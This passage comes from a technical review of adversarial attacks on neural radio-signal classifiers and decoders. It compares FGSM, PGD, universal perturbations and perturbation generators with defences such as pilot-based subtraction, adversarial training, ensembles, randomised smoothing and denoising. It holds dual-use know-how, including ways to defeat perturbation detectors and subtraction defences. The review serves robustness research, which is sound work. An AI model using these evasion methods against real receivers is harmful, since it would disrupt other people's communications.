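In the same test, the attacker also had no knowledge of the model. Sadeghi and Larsson computed the perturbation on a substitute, a fully connected network with five hidden layers, and used it against the convolutional VT-CNN2. The randomly shifted perturbation from the substitute was about as effective as an aligned one computed on VT-CNN2 itself.

This is strong evidence that the attack needs neither the exact timing nor the exact model, but it comes from only one substitute and one target. The simulation also added the perturbation directly to the received signal. Kim and colleagues later showed that perturbations can fail over the air if their design ignores the channel.

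Researchers still use the principal-component attack as a test. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) includes it, along with FGSM, among its attacks on modulation classifiers.

### Learning and subtracting a fixed perturbation

The property that makes a universal perturbation convenient for the attacker also helps the receiver. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, showed that a receiver can learn a perturbation that never changes and remove it. They used pilots, which are signals that the receiver knows in advance:

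1. The transmitter sends a pilot x, and the receiver gets x + δ + n, where δ is the perturbation and n is noise.
2. The receiver subtracts x, which leaves δ + n.
3. It repeats this for many pilots and averages the results. The noise differs each time and mostly cancels, but δ remains.
4. From then on, it subtracts the estimate of δ from every signal before classifying it.

Averaging K pilots divides the power of the remaining noise by K. Bahramali and colleagues used 10,000 pilots, which reduces the noise power by 40 dB. If the perturbation is as strong as the noise before averaging, the error in the estimate has a ten-thousandth of the perturbation's power. At one million samples per second, 10,000 windows of 128 samples take 1.28 seconds.

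Averaging works as a defence only if δ arrives with the same phase and timing each time, or if the receiver corrects the differences first. The receiver also needs a cooperative transmitter, which is normally available in a communication link but may not be when the receiver is classifying the modulation of strangers' signals. Without one, the receiver could listen while the channel is otherwise idle, if the attacker keeps transmitting.

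### A generator of many perturbations

Bahramali and colleagues then designed an attack to withstand this defence. They trained a neural network, called a perturbation generator model, to turn a random number z into a perturbation G(z). Every z can give a different perturbation, and each one has to work on signals the attacker has not seen. Training maximises the average, over sample signals y and random values of z, of

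L(f(y + G(z)), f(y)),

where f is the classifier and its prediction for the unmodified signal serves as the label. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of sample signals and draw a random z.
2. Compute G(z), and scale it down if it exceeds the power limit.
3. Rotate it by a random phase, because the emitter cannot match the phase of the transmitter's signal.
4. Add it to the signals, compute the loss and adjust the generator's weights to increase the loss.

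This objective does not stop the generator from ignoring z and producing almost the same perturbation every time. Bahramali and colleagues saw something close to this in their tests on an autoencoder system, a radio link whose transmitter and receiver are neural networks trained together. A receiver that averaged pilots could still cancel much of the attack. They therefore added a term to the objective that rewards distance between consecutive perturbations, and averaging then stopped helping.

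They also trained a version of the generator to produce perturbations that look like Gaussian noise. This version learned to fool a separate network trained to distinguish its perturbations from actual Gaussian noise. In the autoencoder system, this reduced the detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, from nearly 1 to 0.61 while weakening the attack only slightly. Guessing would score 0.5. Lowering the score to 0.53 weakened the attack much more.

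The modulation recognition test used RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. Without a defence, the generator had no advantage over Sadeghi and Larsson's single vector. With the subtraction defence in place, the single vector reduced accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.67, while the generator reduced it to 0.23.

The two results come from different defenders, however. Against the single vector, the defender averaged 10,000 pilots to get a good estimate of the exact perturbation. Against the generator, the defender knew the generator's structure but not its weights, and so trained a copy and subtracted a perturbation produced by that copy. Bahramali and colleagues report that this made the classifier perform worse, understandably, since subtracting an unrelated perturbation amounts to adding a second one. The defence itself may therefore have caused part of the fall to 0.23, and a defender who noticed the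 problem could stop subtracting.

In the autoencoder system, Bahramali and colleagues also tested a defender who had the generator's exact weights and could remove the attack's effect completely. They consider such knowledge unlikely, but the result raises doubt about how varied the perturbations were. If different values of z gave very different perturbations, the receiver could not work out from the weights alone which one to subtract.

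The generator also loses the benefit of repeating one vector, which is that the receiver always gets a circular shift of it. When an emitter keeps changing vectors, the receiver may get the end of one and the beginning of another. The simulations included random phases but no random delays, so they do not show how much this would weaken the attack.

Bahramali and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a defence. It was less effective than subtraction, but again worked better against the single vector than against the generator. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) proposes a classifier that can reject a suspicious signal instead of labelling it.

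### The case against FGSM

Bahramali and colleagues give FGSM as their example of an attack that "can not be trivially applied" to wireless systems, because the attacker does not know the signal. This is true for the attacker they consider, a separate transmitter that interferes with someone else's signal.

The argument applies equally to PGD and every other input-specific method, so it is not an objection to FGSM's single step or its use of the sign. It also does not cover every wireless attack. A transmitter that hides its own modulation already has its signal, and Flowers and colleagues used FGSM in that role. Gradients can still be useful when the signal is unknown, since Algorithm 2 uses gradients computed at other signals.

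Bahramali and colleagues reasoned from the attacker's situation and did not test FGSM, so their experiments do not show how well an FGSM perturbation made for one radio signal would work on another. For photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that reusing one image's perturbation on other images was much less effective than using a universal perturbation.

### Identifying LoRa devices

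Ma and colleagues tested FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations in one study, on classifiers that identify LoRa devices by their hardware distortions. They recorded real packets from twenty devices two metres from the receiver, in an office with a clear line of sight. The devices formed two groups of ten, and each classifier had to identify the devices in one group. They trained a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a signal step by step. Without an attack, the convolutional network identified 97.6% of packets correctly.

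Ma and colleagues used real recordings but added every perturbation digitally at the classifier's input, without transmitting any. Their decibel figures therefore measure changes to the processed spectrogram, not transmitter power.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the convolutional network and its input, PGD made the network misclassify 96.2% of packets at a PSR of −54 dB, compared with 87.2% for FGSM. The universal perturbations came from the 2016 algorithm. When the attacker knew neither the victim's data nor its model, a universal perturbation made the LSTM misclassify 88.2% of packets at −30 dB.

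The signal in that test was only loosely "unknown", because the attacker's data came from separate recordings of the same ten devices and the substitute was an LSTM that differed from the target only in the size of its first layer. A further experiment used more varied pairs of networks. Perturbations made on one recurrent network nearly always fooled another on about 90% of packets. The convolutional networks were harder to attack, and using a substitute similar to the target did not reliably help. A perturbation from a smaller convolutional network fooled the main one on 52.3% of packets, while one from a GRU fooled it on 86.8%.

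The 90% misclassification rate is an upper limit, because at high power a universal perturbation makes the classifier assign every packet to the same device. If ten devices transmit equally often, a tenth of the packets come from that device and are labelled correctly. An input-specific attack does not have this limit, because it can push each packet towards a different wrong label.

The most demanding test combined several practical constraints:

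- The attacker recorded one group of devices, and the victim's classifier identified the other.
- The attacker's network differed from the victim's.
- The attacker had recorded its data months before the attack.
- The perturbation covered only part of the preamble, because the attacker had to synchronise first.

Under these conditions, a perturbation made on a GRU caused the convolutional network to misclassify 81.7% of packets at −18 dB, while noise of the same power caused hardly any errors. The study's conclusion gives 80.5% for this setting. The attacker still knew the radio protocol and its public preamble, and the simulation placed the perturbation directly on the spectrogram.

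### The price of not knowing the input

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for a radio classifier. At a PSR of −40 dB, with full knowledge of the model, FGSM and PGD both misled the LSTM and the GRU on nearly 100% of packets. The universal perturbation misled the LSTM on about 80% of packets and the GRU on about 60%. Attacking without the input therefore lowered the success rate by 20 to 40 percentage points at equal power, and the ceiling alone accounts for ten of those points.

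Against the convolutional network, a universal perturbation needed far more power than FGSM. Computed on that same network, it reached 83.8% at −16 dB, while FGSM reached 87.2% at −54 dB. The difference in power is 38 dB, a factor of more than 6,000. Both power levels refer to the spectrogram, so one should not expect the same factor over the air.

Sadeghi and Larsson's results suggest that attacks on modulation classifiers also succeed less often when the signal is unknown. Their input-specific Algorithm 1 made VT-CNN2 misclassify every signal when the perturbation was as strong as the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, that is a PSR of −10 dB, where Algorithm 2, which works without the input, reduced accuracy by about half. If the accuracy test for Algorithm 2 used that SNR, as the timing test did, the two attacks had equal power. But Algorithm 1 also searches for the nearest wrong class, so knowledge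 of the input is not the only difference between them.

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* has a cleaner test, though its targets correct errors in received data and do not classify signals. It gave every attack the same length limit, a thousandth of the signal's length. The paper calls this a thousandth of the signal's energy, but a limit on length makes it a millionth. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between attacks. These are the results for one neural decoder, called CrossMPT, with a 121-bit code at the highest signal-to-noise setting:

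| Perturbation | Frames per decoding failure |
|---|---|
| None | 17,000 |
| Random | 3,800 |
| Universal, from averaged gradients | 510 |
| Universal, from the first principal component | 190 |
| FGM | 110 |
| PGD | 30 |

FGM caused 1.7 times as many failures as the principal-component attack, and PGD more than six times as many. Across the four codes tested with this decoder at the same setting, FGM caused 1.6 to 3.2 times as many failures and PGD 6 to 13 times as many. An attacker who doesn't know the input therefore loses little compared with a single gradient step, but much more compared with an attack that uses the input repeatedly.

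### What each attack needs and achieves

| Attack | Input known | Model known | Timing known | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, Sadeghi and Larsson | Yes | Yes | Yes | All signals misclassified with the perturbation as strong as the noise |
| Algorithm 2, Sadeghi and Larsson | No | Yes | Yes | Accuracy about halved at −10 dB |
| Algorithm 2 with a substitute and random shifts, Sadeghi and Larsson | No | No | No | About as effective as with the model and timing known |
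| Single vector against subtraction, Bahramali and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 |
| Generator against subtraction, Bahramali and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23 |
| FGSM, Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.2% of packets misclassified at −54 dB (convolutional) |
| PGD, Ma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | 96.2% misclassified at −54 dB (convolutional) |
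| Universal, Ma and colleagues | No | No, but similar | Yes | 88.2% misclassified at −30 dB (LSTM) |
| Universal with practical constraints, Ma and colleagues | No | No | Roughly, from the preamble | 81.7% misclassified at −18 dB (convolutional) |

Figures from different studies are not comparable. VT-CNN2 makes many mistakes without an attack, while the device classifiers make few, and the power ratios refer to I/Q samples in one case and spectrograms in the other. Even within one study, the universal attack's 88.2% is not directly comparable with FGSM's 87.2%, because it is for a different network and a perturbation about 250 times as strong.

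## Does surviving FGSM show that a radio classifier is robust?

Surviving FGSM does not show that a radio classifier is robust. Accuracy under FGSM measures how well the classifier resists a single step by an attacker who has its exact input and weights. An outsider attacking over the air does not have the input, and the channel distorts the transmitted signal, so the test overstates that threat. It also understates the worst case, because an attacker who has the input and weights can take more than one step. On photographs, a network trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but failed completely under the multi-step attack PGD.

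FGSM is still a routine test for modulation classifiers. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, for example, describes it alongside PGD, a variant of PGD with momentum, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. How much such a test shows about a defence depends largely on which network supplied the gradients and how much power each attack used.

### Speed against size

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, objected that most attacks on modulation classifiers up to then had used FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues had built for speed and not to find the smallest perturbation. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack instead. Like the slow search of 2013, it minimises a sum:

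|r|² + c·max(0, highest other score − score of t),

where r is the perturbation, t is a wrong class and c sets the balance. If t scores 3 and the best other class scores 5, the second term is 2c. It falls to zero once t has the highest score, and from then on the search only shortens r.

Usama and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a fully connected network, using the eight digital modulations in the RML2016.10a dataset. They then tested the same examples on eight classifiers of other kinds, including nearest neighbours, a support vector machine and a random forest. They report a clear drop in accuracy and call these conventional methods equally vulnerable.

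They are right that FGSM can waste power, since it uses the full ε even when half would be enough. This objection applies less to Sadeghi and Larsson, whom they list as using an FGSM variant, because that attack searches each of its directions for the shortest step that fools the classifier. The critics' own experiment also doesn't show how much FGSM understates a classifier's weakness, because they did not run FGSM for comparison or report the power of their perturbations. An attack with no limit on power will eventually fool almost any classifier, so its success rate means little unless the power it needed is also reported.

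### Training on adversarial examples

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, trained modulation classifiers on PGD examples and tested them with a longer version of the same attack, 20 steps instead of 7. They computed the test perturbations on the trained network itself, so the attack took the defence into account. They also ran a second test in which noise, 20 dB below the signal, arrived after the perturbation. The table shows accuracy on RML2018.01a, a dataset with 24 modulations and SNRs from −20 to 30 dB, when the perturbation is 20 dB below the signal:

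| Network and training | No attack | PGD | PGD, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant, ordinary | 45.2% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| VT-CNN2 variant, adversarial | 37.2% | 25.1% | 26.8% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 17.7% | 25.1% |
| ResNet, adversarial | 36.1% | 32.5% | 32.8% |

The noise alone raised the ordinary ResNet's accuracy under attack by more than seven points, so assuming that an attacker has direct access overstates how well the attack works. Adversarial training made both networks more accurate under attack, but the ResNet gained 15 points there and lost almost 25 on unmodified signals. The training therefore improves the ResNet's overall accuracy only if an attacker perturbs more than about 63% of the signals. For the smaller network, the threshold is about 29%.

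Training on stronger perturbations did not always help. A ResNet trained at 15 dB was less accurate than the one trained at 20 dB in every test, even against attacks at 15 dB.

In a separate experiment on RML2016.10a, the adversarially trained network could no longer distinguish QAM16 from QAM64. Maroto and colleagues believe the perturbation was strong enough to turn one modulation into the other. If so, no classifier could have told them apart, so the low accuracy does not reflect a flaw in the network. They suggest setting the perturbation limit separately for each modulation.

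They did not measure accuracy under FGSM, which they describe as the weaker attack, so their results cannot show whether accuracy under FGSM predicts accuracy under PGD. They used FGSM to examine what the networks had learned, taking one targeted step towards BPSK on simulated signals with only Gaussian noise. For a BPSK signal, the ordinary network's gradient moved the symbols in seemingly random directions. For a QPSK signal, the adversarially trained network's gradient moved the symbols further towards BPSK's valid points than the ordinary network's did at the same power. The adversarially trained network still did not label the signal BPSK.

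In *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, Baishya and Manoj (2024) wanted to build robust classifiers for small devices. They first trained VT-CNN2 to imitate the output probabilities of a larger network, a technique called distillation. In one version, they then pruned the largest layer by setting 96.5% of its 2.7 million weights to zero. Finally, they trained on a mixture of PGD and FGSM examples because FGSM examples take less computation than PGD examples. They kept the largest layer fixed during this training to reduce computation further.

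| Network | Accuracy before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VT-CNN2 | 73.31% | 66.98% |
| Distilled | 77.97% | 75.61% |
| Distilled and pruned | 77.07% | 73.41% |

These figures are for unmodified signals at an SNR of 10 dB. Baishya and Manoj then ran white-box tests with FGM, FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise and both networks had been adversarially trained, the distilled network's gain over the standard one was 15% under FGSM and about 20% under PGD. The pruned network's gains were 12% and about 20%. The FGSM results therefore correctly indicated that the distilled and pruned networks would do better than the standard one under PGD, but understated their advantage.

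Two things make me-too confidence in these gains premature.

Training on the mixture protected the distilled network better against PGD than training on PGD examples alone. Baishya and Manoj attribute this to the greater variety of gradient directions, but gradient masking could produce the same result. Testing with adversarial examples transferred from another network would help distinguish between these explanations.

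The second is the choice of attacks. Usama and colleagues point out that the Carlini-Wagner attack defeated defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers. The five tests here did not include that attack. Baishya and Manoj distilled at a "temperature" of 10, which means dividing the scores by 10 before softmax, then ran the network at a temperature of 1. A network trained this way can learn such large scores that its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, which makes the gradient of the loss tiny. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, but an entry that the computer rounds to zero has no sign. The later adversarial training may have removed this problem, and a test with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the scores, could have confirmed that.

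### Attacks computed on a different network

Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence that relies on the limited transfer of perturbations between networks. Their receiver averages the outputs of several networks, half of which take I/Q samples and half the signal's frequency components, computed with a Fourier transform. They trained every network with added Gaussian noise. A perturbation made for one kind of input often failed against networks that take the other. With the perturbation 5 dB stronger than the noise, a single gradient step reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network that takes I/Q samples to 39.14%, while its counterpart that takes frequency components still classified 89.50% of the same signals correctly.

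They call this step FGSM, but their formula scales the gradient to a fixed power without taking its sign, which makes it FGM. Baishya and Manoj treat the two as separate attacks, so "accuracy under FGSM" means something different in each study.

Sahay and colleagues tested the whole ensemble with perturbations computed on VT-CNN2, a network outside it. Under the basic iterative method, with the perturbation 8 dB stronger than the noise, the ensemble raised accuracy from 22.23% to 90.53%. An ensemble of identical networks on a single kind of input reached only 25.94%. The full ensemble also did better than the other defences against the single-step attack, but all these attacks depended on transferring from VT-CNN2. An iterated attack that is stronger than a single-step one on the network used to compute it may not be stronger on another network, as Kurakin and colleagues had found for photographs.

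An attack computed on the whole ensemble could raise the average loss even when an attack computed on one network does not. Suppose two networks have the loss gradients (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) at the same signal. FGSM computed on the first network moves the signal by (ε, −ε), which raises the first loss by 1.2ε and lowers the second by 1.2ε, so the average stays the same. An attacker who knows both networks can add the gradients to get (0.8, 0.8) and move the signal by (ε, ε), which raises both losses by 0.8ε. The Fourier transform does not prevent this, because it is linear and the attacker can backpropagate through it. Sahay and colleagues designed their defence for attackers without this knowledge, and the evidence supports it only against those attackers.

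Their Carlini-Wagner results also show why the smallest perturbation is not always the hardest test. When the attack was set to find the shortest perturbation on I/Q samples, VT-CNN2's accuracy fell to 16.53%, but the ensemble's was 99.67%. Such a perturbation moves a signal just across VT-CNN2's decision boundary, and it may not cross another network's boundary, which lies elsewhere. Raising the attack's confidence setting makes it search for a more confident misclassification, which should improve transfer. At the highest value tested, however, VT-CNN2 itself classified 94.13% of the signals correctly, so the attack mostly failed on its own target. The ensemble's 99.25% accuracy in that test is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

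Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, chose a defence that removes the samples an attack exploits most:

1. A separate network decides whether the signal is under attack.
2. For labelled signals under the same attack, the receiver estimates each sample's Shapley value, a measure of how much it helps or harms the correct answer.
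3. The receiver deletes the positions with the most harmful average values.
4. It fine-tunes the classifier on attacked signals without those positions.

The detector correctly identified about 97% of unmodified signals and passed them to the original classifier. At ε = 0.1, the defence raised accuracy over the undefended network by about 25 percentage points under FGSM, 51 under the basic iterative method and 34 under PGD. It also beat the other defences by more than 20 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

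The larger gains under iterated attacks do not show that the defence handles them better, because those attacks could not use the full ε. Both took ten steps. The step sizes that Dong and colleagues report, together with PGD's random start, allow at most these changes per component:

| Nominal ε | FGSM | Basic iterative method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0175 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
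| 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.0325 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

At the highest setting, FGSM had at least six times the power of either iterated attack, so the comparison cannot show whether accuracy under FGSM predicts accuracy under PGD at equal strength.

Dong and colleagues also generated the attacked signals before fine-tuning, so the perturbations targeted the old network. The fine-tuned network could have learned to recognise these perturbations, and even to infer the label from them, as in label leaking. An adapted attack would use gradients from the fine-tuned network, restricted to the positions that network keeps, and would also try to fool the detector.

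### Adding noise and removing it

Kim and colleagues chose randomised smoothing, a defence that does not require the receiver to know the attack. It adds several copies of each training signal to the training set, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Small values of σ (0.001 and 0.005) made VT-CNN2 more accurate at every perturbation strength tested. Part of this improvement may come from ordinary data augmentation, since the network had more parameters than training signals. More noise protected better against strong perturbations but made the network more vulnerable to weak ones.

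Sahay and colleagues tested the same kind of training against transferred perturbations. It raised accuracy from 22.23% to 47.86% in the test described above, but on their second dataset accuracy was about the same as with no defence.

Smoothing can also certify answers while the classifier is in use. The receiver makes 20 noisy copies of an incoming signal, classifies each and counts the votes for the two most common labels. It accepts the winner only if a fair coin would give a split that uneven or worse at most 5% of the time. For one perturbed QAM64 signal, the vote was 14 for QAM64 and 6 for QAM16. A coin gives a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, so the classifier abstained. Fifteen votes for QAM64 would have been enough. For another signal, all 20 votes were for QAM64, and Kim and colleagues count that answer as certified with 95% confidence.

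No length is given for the perturbations that the certificate covers, but it can be estimated with the standard formula for Gaussian smoothing. If the true share of votes for the winner is p, no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies. Twenty votes out of 20 imply, with 95% confidence, that p is at least 0.86, so Φ⁻¹(p) is at least about 1.08. With σ = 0.001, the guaranteed length is about 0.0011. A signal in RML2016.10a has length 1. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has length 0.32, nearly 300 times the guaranteed length, so the certificate, though valid, covers only extremely weak attacks.

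Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the perturbation in these tests but did not compare FGSM with iterated attacks, so the tests do not show whether surviving FGSM predicts surviving an iterated attack. An attack adapted to the vote would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input before each step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, try to remove the perturbation instead. They mix clean signals x with random noise n in varying proportions,

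t·x + (1 − t)·n,

and train a network to recover x from the mixture and the value of t. A value of 1 means a clean signal and 0 pure noise. In use, the receiver gives the network an incoming signal with a fixed value of t, as if the perturbation were noise, and classifies the output. A low t removes more of the perturbation but also damages the signal.

The tests used signals from RML2018.01a at an SNR of 10 dB and seven attacks other than FGSM: PGD, the basic iterative method, its momentum version, AutoAttack, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NES, which needs no gradients from the model. Under PGD, accuracy with the denoiser was at least 20.58% higher in relative terms than with PGD training, so if PGD training gave 50% accuracy, the denoiser would give at least 60.3%. On unmodified signals, the relative gain was 10.20%.

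The best value of t depended on the attack. Stronger gradient-sign attacks required more denoising, and the version with momentum was the hardest to remove. The lightest denoising worked best against DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NES. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, this fits the ensemble results, since a perturbation that barely crosses the boundary is easy to undo. The Carlini-Wagner attack that Usama and colleagues recommended is therefore a demanding test of an unprotected network but can be an easy test of a defence that alters the input.

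Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who computes the perturbation from the clean signal and the classifier. An attacker who also knows the denoiser can backpropagate through both networks, because the denoiser is differentiable and runs only once per signal. The defended classifier's accuracy under PGD is evidence of robustness to such an attacker only if the PGD gradients were also computed through the denoiser.
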